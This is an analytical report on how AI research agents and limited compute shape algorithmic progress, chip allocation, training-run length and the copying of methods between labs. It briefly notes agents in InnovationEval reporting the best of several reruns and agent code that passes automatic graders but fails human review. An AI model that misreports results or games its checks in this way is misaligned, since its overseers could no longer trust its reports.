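Even if researchers can find ideas easily, the gains may depend on training larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. At about 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than it was with the older LSTM design. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization raised the total to about 76 times, which is about 1/290 of the earlier estimate.

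They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a large training budget for 2023. At that size, the total gain was a factor of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. "Chinchilla rebalancing", which means training a smaller model on more text for the same compute, contributed 3.7, and all the scale-independent improvements together contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total.

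This result depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the trend has to hold for another five orders of magnitude. If the multiplier grows as a power of compute,

m(C) = m(C₀) × (C / C₀)ᵏ

then an error of 0.1 in k changes the answer by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3, over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction and found that the two large changes still made up most of the gain. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

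Another objection comes from data on open models. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that the model Gopher matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, although its developers described no algorithm that would obviously explain the difference. Better data or many unpublished details might explain it. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible with both, since their total is still 6.5 times lower than the estimate they set out to explain. Agents would be well suited to finding gains of this kind, which come from a lot of patient work rather than one great discovery.

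If the result is roughly right, a company with abundant agents but a fixed supply of chips can no longer increase its gains from an old idea like the transformer by training a larger model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much this would slow progress, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, as compute grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that improvement would have come from the single switch to transformers. A company that extrapolates the historical rate to a period with fixed chips will probably overestimate its progress, unless its agents make up the difference with new ideas.

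Gundlach and colleagues argue that a limit on compute makes transformative ideas harder to find as well as harder to benefit from, because such ideas may look modest in a small run. Some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. Agents could propose thousands of these and have no way to identify them without large runs.

Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If each new level of compute makes new ideas worthwhile, then the ideas that suit today's largest runs are mostly unexplored, because very few people have had the compute to look for them. A company that froze its chips at today's level and added a vast amount of research labour might find many of them. Mixture-of-experts may be a gain that people underestimated because of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2x, but two other studies that Forethought cites put it at 7x for 10²² operations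 and 20x for 10²⁰, respectively. Those two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

The history of pretraining doesn't show which effect is larger, because it contains only two large scale-dependent changes and both happened while compute was growing quickly. The slower rate at fixed compute seems a sensible starting estimate when people do the research, but it's weak evidence of what a hundred times as much research labour would find.

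### Predicting a large run from small ones

Researchers often find that trends from small models are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main cause is poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before a training run.

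The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a curve to the results and checked it on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no trend. With 16, the trend was still too noisy to use. It was clear with 64 but accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

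Few researchers tune a small model 256 times, but agents could do it routinely. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. One run at a billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million, so 256 of the small runs use less than half a percent of the compute of the large one. This is probably the clearest case of research labour substituting for experiment compute, because more careful work on small models yields information that would otherwise require a larger run. It doesn't settle how far labour can replace compute in general, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution.

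Lourie and colleagues tested their method on a real dispute over whether transformers should apply normalisation before or after each of their main steps. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The team reached the same answer with models of at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. They already knew the accepted answer, so this was a less demanding test than a new question would have been.

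The trial also showed why the method is hard to automate completely. A fitted curve flattens out at some lowest possible error, or floor, and small runs give very little information about where that is. Placing normalisation after the step appeared to be better at large enough scale when the team estimated a separate floor for each design, but placing it before remained better when they assumed a shared floor. They chose "before" because that design was also easier to tune and did better at the sizes where the data were most reliable. An agent told to extend both curves and take the lower one could have picked the wrong design. Reporting the best of several reruns, as the agents in InnovationEval did, would also make this kind of comparison unreliable.

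A more important limitation is that the method works for changes to the model but not for changes to the data. With the training text held fixed, two models that predict it equally well tend to have the same abilities, so researchers can compare designs by prediction error alone. When the text changes, equal prediction error no longer implies similar abilities, so researchers have to measure performance on actual tasks, where small models often score no better than chance. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks followed a reliable trend. This matters a lot if Patel and Han are right that data has contributed more than recipes to recent progress. Their own small runs did detect large gains from better data, so small tests of data can be useful, but a company can't be as sure that the ranking will hold at larger scale. Forethought cites one study in which filtering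 the training text helped at low compute and became harmful at high compute.

Small tests may work even less well for reasoning training, because reinforcement learning can't teach a model anything unless the model sometimes succeeds. A model that makes 64 attempts at each problem will solve 96% of problems at least once if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, but fewer than 1% of problems if the chance is one in 10,000. The same method could therefore look excellent on one model and worthless on a smaller one, with no gradual trend in between that researchers could use to predict the difference. Forethought thinks it likely that such methods depend strongly on scale, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Easier problems would help a small model learn, but the results may not carry over to hard ones. However, researchers can test these methods on existing large models.

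### How large the last test has to be

For changes to the model itself, these results allow a rough estimate of the time that would remain. Lourie and colleagues found that well-tuned trends held for about a tenfold increase in model size and became unreliable beyond that. A tenfold increase in size means a hundredfold increase in compute. If the same held near the frontier, which nobody outside the companies can check, the last test before a frontier run would need about 1% of that run's compute.

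Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier run would take 100 days, and the last test would take one day on the same chips or ten days on a tenth of them. Agents could prepare the test in hours and analyse the results overnight, but running it would still take ten days unless the company gave it more chips. For a single idea, ten days is short compared with months of meetings and debugging.

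If agents produce many ideas, testing each one separately takes a lot of compute. Fifty tests, each using 1% of the frontier run's compute, would together use half as much as that run. The company could save compute by testing several ideas together, but their improvements can overlap. Forethought reports one set of changes, from the first version of the Gundlach paper, that gave a 1.3x gain together, though their separate gains multiply to 3.5x. One bad idea can also make a bundle of good ones fail. If a bundle of 16 fails because of one idea, repeatedly splitting it in half will find that idea in four more tests. If each test takes ten days, the search takes forty days, however quickly the agents think, because each split depends on the previous result. Testing all 16 ideas separately at the same time would take ten days but need 16 times as many chips.

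## Compute plans and the time a frontier run takes

An idea that has passed its scale-up experiments still needs chips for a frontier run, and by then the company has usually assigned those chips to something else. Contracts set the number of new chips and their rough delivery dates months ahead, and managers plan experiments, training runs and service to customers around those dates. To use the idea early, the company has to cut back one of its existing plans. Agents may be able to plan better than people, but they run on the same scarce chips.

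### How companies divide their chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments, not final training runs. According to Denain and Wu, AI companies also use R&D compute to generate synthetic training data and train models they never release.

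Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers.

If experiments still use more compute than final runs, they are the largest pool of research chips a manager could divert to a frontier run. Diverting them would speed up work on one idea but delay the ideas queued after it.

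Companies have only begun to publish such figures themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic:Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results for one week in July. About 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research, as did about 12% of the compute for R&D that AI systems carried out. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capability. Both are shares of research compute, so an outsider can't use them to work out how many chips serve customers or run agents.

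*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies account for every chip-hour. In its illustrative breakdown, 64% of compute goes to R&D that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% sits idle, and small shares go to other uses.

### What better planning could change

A planner first needs to forecast what each use of the chips would bring. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this, and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes its job as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. One of the main tools is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds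 later. Agents could update these forecasts after every experiment instead of before a quarterly planning meeting.

They could also reassign chips more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a third of its chips to serve customers, and that on average only 70% of those are busy because demand falls at night. Software that reassigned the idle chips every hour would free 10% of the company's compute. Short experiments could use that compute, but a frontier run could not easily do so, because it needs a large, steady block of chips for months. Some of the idle 7% in Dean and Larsen's example is also hard to recover, since it includes backups that a company keeps in case working chips fail.

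Faster planning matters more when a good idea arrives during a frontier run. Say the idea has a compute multiplier of m and the run is a fraction f of the way through. If the company starts again but keeps the original finishing date, the new run gets only 1 − f of the planned compute and uses it m times as well. Restarting pays if

m × (1 − f) > 1

In a 100-day run, an idea with a multiplier of 1.2 justifies a restart only before about day 17. A multiplier of 2 justifies one until day 50, and a multiplier of 10 until day 90. Most ideas have small multipliers, so most can't be used in the run unless they are ready near the start. A company that isn't sure of the multiplier should be even more reluctant to restart.

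Changing the recipe partway through a run wastes less compute than starting again. If an idea multiplies effective compute by m and is added when a fraction f of the run is complete, the run ends with roughly f + m(1 − f) times the planned effective compute. An idea with a multiplier of 1.2 that arrives at the halfway point therefore still adds about 10%. The company can save a copy of the model before the change and go back to it if the results get worse. Companies are reluctant to change a run midway in large part because it requires skilled attention, which agents can supply around the clock. However, loss is a less reliable guide to the results when the change is to the training text.

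Someone also has to approve the change. OpenAI reported in September that people still decide whether to scale up or pause its systems. If a planning agent finds a better use for the chips on Monday and the committee meets on Friday, the company loses four days. That adds little to a run of several months, but it is four times as long as a one-day test.

### What planning cannot change

Better planning does little to bring new chips sooner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records their sale. Part of that lag is installation, which can be shortened. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took place "within weeks".

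The waits further back in the supply chain are much longer. Tom's Hardware reports that two large makers of the fast memory in AI chips have sold all their output for the year. High-power electrical transformers take three to five years to arrive, switchgear manufacturers have full order books into 2028, and a new connection to the power grid takes three to seven years. The article cites an analysis that expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 to open late or never. An agent could write a better purchase order, but it would still face these waits.

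A company with enough money can rent a frontier run's worth of existing chips faster than it can have new ones built. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. But other companies want these chips too, and by the time of that analysis in May, the hourly price of a GPU had risen by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises another estimate from the same month, that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

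Some of the compute a company pays for may not be available to its researchers. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own services, and Epoch AI estimates that serving Claude this way used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may not control the chips involved, in which case it couldn't move them to research.

Planners have more room than these limits suggest because the supply of compute is growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a company's stock of chips quadruples every year, it grows by 46% in 100 days. Managers could leave part of each delivery unassigned and use it for experiments that are easy to interrupt, so that chips are available when someone has a very good idea.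 They could do this without AI, but the reserve wastes less compute if agents can stop and restart the experiments without losing work.

### When another agent is worth its chips

Udinmwen reports that running agents can cost up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. Assuming this reflects the cost of the chips and an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, that would pay for about 380 H100s running all day. Those chips could instead run nearly fifty experiments at once, each on eight H100s. Barnett found that experiments of about that size would have been enough for roughly half of the past innovations he studied.

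Other agents cost far less. Anthropic's weak-supervision project used nine, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so their 800 combined hours of work took less than four days. The $18,000 of compute comes to $22.50 per agent-hour, enough for nine H100s per agent at the same assumed price.

Whether to run another agent depends on what its chips would otherwise do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

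software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people or agents, and E is the compute used to test their ideas. Tadepalli argues that the two inputs limit each other, because a company gains little from extra ideas it can't test or from spare chips when it has no good ideas to test.

Suppose an agent does the work of q researchers and runs on c chips taken from experiments. It adds 0.55 × q/L to the rate of progress, as a proportion, and the lost experiments subtract 0.45 × c/E. The agent is worth running if the first amount is larger, which means

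c / q < 1.22 × E / L

An agent is worth running if it needs fewer chips to do one researcher's work than about 1.2 times the number of experiment chips per researcher. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. An agent that uses nine chips and does half a researcher's work needs 18 chips to do the work of one researcher. That is well under the limit of 122, so the company should run many more agents. Each new agent increases labour (L) and leaves fewer chips for experiments (E), which lowers the limit until another agent would no longer be worth its chips.

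If agents end up doing nearly all the work, the best split under the formula is 55% of R&D compute for running agents and 45% for experiments. Without agents, experiments could use all of that compute. The 55% is only illustrative because the formula's exponents are assumptions. If labour can't replace experiments as easily as the formula implies, the company should stop adding agents much sooner.

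The rule is simpler for an agent that saves compute, which only has to free more than it uses. An agent that runs on nine chips and makes a 1,000-chip job 1% more efficient frees ten chips, a net gain of one, even if it contributes no new ideas. Agents that stop hopeless runs early can also save more compute than they use.

A company could take some of the chips for its agents from those that serve customers instead of those that run experiments. It would then give up revenue that would have helped pay for the next delivery of chips. That may be worthwhile for a few months, but a company that rents nearly all its compute can't do it for long without outside money.

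### The length of the run as a floor

Once a frontier run has started, thinking faster does not finish it sooner. Its length is

run time = operations / (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed reached)

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 300,000 of them, at 40% of their peak speed, would take 96 days. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve the run time, up to the point where coordinating them takes too much time, but the developer would have to obtain the extra chips.

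An idea that can only be used in a new frontier run takes at least as long as that run to produce a gain. If runs of length T follow one another without a gap, an idea that becomes ready at a random moment waits an average of T/2 for the next run to start and then T for it to finish. With 100-day runs, the average delay is 150 days, even if agents make every other step instant.

The company chooses T, however, and faster progress gives it a reason to choose a smaller one. A longer run puts more compute into the model but leaves it with older ideas. On average, the ideas in the company's latest model are 1.5T old. If new ideas multiply effective compute by g each year, and T is in years, then

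effective compute of the latest model ∝ T × g^(−1.5T)

This is largest when T = 1 / (1.5 × ln g). If g is 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess for the current rate, the best run length is 106 days. If g is 100x a year, it is 53 days. The calculation ignores post-training, safety testing and the benefits that some ideas bring only in very large runs, all of which favour longer runs. Still, if agents made ideas arrive much faster, the floor on run length would probably fall, and each model would be trained with less compute.

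Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reach a similar conclusion in a different way in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a case where AI systems could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Training each new generation could take months, and they count this as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. They expect it to slow progress but not necessarily prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have repeatedly made training more efficient, and a company could use such gains to shorten its runs.

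Suppose, optimistically, that each generation of models finds a 4x efficiency gain, and the company uses a factor of 2 to halve the length of the next run and the other factor of 2 to improve the model. If the first run took 100 days, the next would take 50, then 25, and all the runs together would take less than 200 days, however many there were. But each generation would have to find its 4x gain in half the time the last one had, which is difficult when ideas get harder to find.

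There is better historical evidence for the efficiency gains than for the way the company would use them. Forethought itself notes that developers tend to be much more excited by a more capable model than by one that is no more capable but costs less to run.

The opposite extreme is a company that never shortens its runs and must retrain from scratch to use any new idea. Eth and Davidson's simplest model can be adapted to this case. The company starts with one AI researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. With no delay for retraining, the doublings come faster each time, and the calculated efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

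If every run takes three months, and each new model uses only papers finished before its run began, the company has 8 AI researchers after a year, 64 after eighteen months and 1,024 after two years, counting only complete doublings. That is three doublings in the first year and seven in the second. Progress still accelerates, but people would have years to notice it instead of months. This version probably exaggerates the delay, because many ways of running a model more efficiently don't require training a new one.

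### Ways round the floor

Shorter runs from scratch can use any kind of idea, including a new network design. But a company that halves the length of its run on the same chips also halves its training compute, and it loses some of the benefit of any method that works best in large runs. For example, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a company that kept training smaller models to save time would give up part of that gain.

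Continued training starts from an existing model, so the company keeps the benefit of earlier training. It works well for better training text and changes to the training procedure, but poorly for a new network design, because the old network's weights usually can't be reused. It also captures only part of an idea's value. If a model has had 100 days of training and new data has a multiplier of 2, then another 20 days on that data are worth about 40 days of the old training, for a total of 140. A fresh 100-day run on the new data would be worth 200. Continued training brings less than half of the gain in a fifth of the time, so the better choice depends on how soon the next idea will arrive.

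Companies can also improve a model without changing its pretraining, as DeepSeek did with R1. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining often raised performance in a particular domain as much as using more than 5x the training compute would, and occasionally as much as about 100x would. Those figures include better prompts and software as well as further training, and a gain in one domain may do little for others. This route includes new feedback methods and new sets of practice problems, but they can't give a model abilities that are entirely out of its reach. Large reinforcement learning runs can also take a long time, so this route may have its own minimum time.

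The quickest gains come from using a finished model better. An agent can write new tools for the model, give it better instructions or let it think for longer, and the company can use the result the same day. Faster inference code is especially valuable in an automated company. If it doubles the number of agents that the same chips can run, research labour doubles without a training run. Longer thinking reduces the number of agents those chips can run, since each agent needs more of them.

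Companies already use most of these routes. Segreto, in the personal newsletter *The Release Clock*, attributes part of the recent speedup in model releases to a switch from annual flagships to smaller updates in between. Companies can make that switch only once, so agents would have to save any further time in producing the updates themselves.

How much the floor matters therefore depends on where future progress comes from. If most of it comes from data, as Patel and Han found for pretraining between 2019 and 2025, a company can add much of each gain to a model it already has. A successor to the transformer would need a new run. With 100-day runs, waiting for the current run to end and then completing the new one would take about five months on average, unless the idea is so good that the company stops the current run to make room for it.

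## How automation would change the spread of a new method

The team that finds a new method is often not the team that trains the company's leading model, so the method first has to spread inside the company. Rival developers may then copy it, and eventually it reaches the people and businesses that use AI. Agents would probably speed up the spread inside a company a great deal and copying by rivals somewhat less. They would speed up adoption across the economy much less, because it depends mostly on other organisations.

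### Inside the company

A large AI company can use a good method in many places, including its pretraining code, several reinforcement learning setups and separate recipes for small and large models. Without agents, someone on each team has to hear about the method, understand it and rewrite it to fit that team's code. An agent can search every codebase for places where the method applies and draft all the changes overnight.

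Agents already write most of Anthropic's code. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower. Adapting a known method to another codebase is better defined than most research work, so agents may well speed it up even more.

Someone still has to review the changes. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites evidence from SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. Suppose an agent adapts a method to 40 codebases and every version passes its automatic tests, but 20 would fail a human review. Finding those 20 means reviewing all 40, which at two hours each takes 80 hours, or about a day for ten people. That adds work, but the delay is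 small if the alternative is waiting months for 40 teams to adapt the method themselves.

Code review can check that a method is implemented correctly, but not that it helps. A method that improved one recipe may overlap with something already in another, so each important recipe needs its own test on real chips. When a method spreads slowly, the first team to adopt it can warn the others if it is flawed, whereas agents could put the same flaw into every recipe in one night. A careful company would try the method in one or two recipes first, even though this would give up some of the time it had saved.

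### How rivals copy a method

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly others can follow a breakthrough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies, including DeepSeek, released their own reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Even a rumour can help, because a company will put more effort into a problem once it knows that somebody has solved it.

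Agents could do much of this reconstruction. In a test before the release of Mythos Preview, METR found that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine learning research. Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test the insights. Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good, and it drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses matter less in copying than in original research, because the copier knows that a solution exists and can compare its own scores with the rival's published ones. But copying isn't yet reliable, since an agent in InnovationEval failed to match SDPO even when given the paper.

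Rivals can also discover a method that nobody has told them about. If k rivals search independently, and each would take an average time T with the same chance of success every month, then

average time until the first rival finds it = T / k

average time until the last rival finds it = T × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)

With four rivals and a T of 12 months, the first finds the method after 3 months on average and the last after 25. If agents made all four search four times as fast, those times would fall to about three weeks and a little over six months. Real companies read the same papers and hire from one another, so their discoveries probably come closer together than in this calculation. A company with several capable rivals can't expect to be the only one with a method for long, although it may stay ahead of the slowest rival for much longer.

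### What keeps a method in

Companies work hard to protect their methods. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A rival that can't discover a method may still be able to copy its results by training on the outputs of a model that uses it. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The copy is worse when the model trained on the outputs is smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs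 scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

A company can block this route by keeping its strongest model to itself or offering it only to selected customers, which also gives it better research agents than its rivals. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen their lead in capability even if their lead in compute stays the same.

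A rival that knows what to do still needs chips and time. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both Chinese companies spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out what works, even when they copy others. If the method needs a new training run of, say, three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

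### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

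A lag of 64 days is too short for a company to study a rival's new model, work out its methods and then complete a three-month training run. Kimi's developer must either have already known most of what it needed or have improved a model it already had, perhaps using a rival's outputs. So these lags mostly reflect companies pursuing similar ideas at the same time, with some slightly ahead of others. Agents would speed up both the followers and the leaders.

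So far, the growing use of agents has not visibly narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, though a one-month change could easily be noise.

The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April, which puts it six to seven months behind. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's later, larger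 figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

GLM-5.3 also shows that restricting a model's release may do little to contain an ability. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at building cyberattacks. About five months after that announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 was probably not quite as good, since Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch AI's index.

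All these figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

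A lag measured in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a follower is L years behind,

leader's advantage in effective compute = g^L

If automation speeds up the whole field, followers have to copy new methods faster to avoid falling further behind. When progress runs at 10x a year, a follower with a three-month lag is behind by a factor of about 1.8. At 100x a year, the same lag puts the follower behind by a factor of 3.2, and the follower would have to cut the lag to six weeks to keep the gap at 1.8.

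### Smooth progress in public, hidden leads in private

Fast copying makes the field's progress smoother because several companies then take turns releasing slightly better models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers' refinements double a method's value every six months. If only one company has the method and it releases a model every six months, the public sees that value double with each release. If three companies share the refinements and one of them releases a model every two months, the public sees a gain of about 26% with each release, which compounds to the same doubling over six months.

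A company that is catching up can make a large jump without setting a record. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on Epoch AI's general capability index in early September 2026, and its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. Some of that difference is presumably due to size, since Flash is Google's cheaper line of models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had already scored 169.

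Secrecy can make steady progress look sudden to outsiders. If a company's unreleased agents let it progress at twice the ordinary pace, and it releases nothing for six months, its staff would see steady improvement. Outsiders would see no change and then a full year's worth of ordinary progress in one release, while rivals would have made only six months' worth. Rivals and governments would have had no chance to react to the steps in between.

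The history of Mythos Preview looks like a mild version of this. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the document that the company published about the model on 7 April. The company did not make the model generally available at that point. Fable 5 reached the public around 9 June, judging by Raschka's dates. If it was the first public model at about that level, Anthropic had been using such a model for about 15 weeks. In that time, effective compute would grow out of public view by a factor of about 1.9 at a rate of 10x a year, or 3.8 at 100x a year.

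Outsiders can also misread the trend. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. When the company's internal models are included, the scores look much more like a general acceleration. Adding the most recent of these internal scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

A company that holds back a model gives up sales, and a rival may release something as good in the meantime. The company can avoid much of this loss by selling a weaker model and keeping the stronger one for research, which becomes more attractive as agents get better at research. Rivals limit how long this can last by rediscovering the leader's methods, but they may do so more slowly than the leader finds new ones if its agents are much better than theirs.

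### Spread through the economy

A new model can take years to change how people work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see such a bottleneck as a starting point for questions, such as whether trials could be made faster.

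This argument is about what happens after a model exists, so it doesn't bear directly on how fast a laboratory can build the next one. A hospital may have to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it benefits from a better model, but an AI company can use that model in its own research the day it is ready, and can train a successor before any hospital has bought the first. Laboratories also have slow procedures, such as having a committee approve large runs, but their managers can change these without the agreement of the rest of society. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. Their doubts about it come from a separate test, in which they asked experts to review papers written by leading agents and the experts rejected the papers.

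The economy affects laboratories indirectly, because customers pay for chips and may also supply data. Reed argues that models become good only at what they can practise, and that no one has recorded the steps involved in most jobs outside coding. On this view, simulations can't fill the gap because they can't reveal what real customers want. If Reed is right, a company that automated all its AI research would still have to put its models to work across the economy before they became good at running a business or negotiating a deal.

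Reed makes an exception for coding, because there the text is the task itself. So even if Reed is right, new training methods could improve quickly inside a laboratory, though the models would improve more at some things than at others. One of Reed's examples also looks weaker now. Reed wrote in May 2026 that Claude wasn't great at Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck as they go. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the best models had gone in six months from struggling with Slay the Spire, a video game of the same type, to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest level of a sequel released this year, about which models have much less information, although top human players win about 95%. However, a model can practise a game millions of times without a customer because the game is scored automatically, whereas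 a company negotiating a merger gets one attempt and may not know for years whether it went well.

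## The argument that experiment compute would remain the limit

Agents could spread a finished method through a company overnight, because copying it takes mostly labour. Finding the method and showing that it works also require experiment compute, and adding agents doesn't give a company more chips. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion therefore expect compute to limit the speed of research even in a fully automated laboratory.

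The argument starts from the fact that AI research is empirical. Researchers can't tell whether a change to a training recipe will help without testing it. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and its researchers think of 120 worth running. If agents propose 10,000, the company can still run only 100. It can choose them more carefully, design them better and stop the bad ones early, but these improvements are limited, and once the company has made them all, more agents won't help.

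Someone who expects the explosion might accept this but reply that the company would at least keep the very fast pace it had reached. The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easy ones, each further gain takes more experiments, so the pace would start to fall if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

### The argument as a formula

Tom Davidson puts the argument in more precise terms in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before trying to rebut it. The version he examines uses a production function, the economist's name for a formula that gives output from inputs:

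Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is a multiple of today's level, so Y = 1 when K and L are both 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and r determines how well one input can replace the other.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead of r, and the two are related by

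elasticity of substitution = 1 / (1 − r)

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

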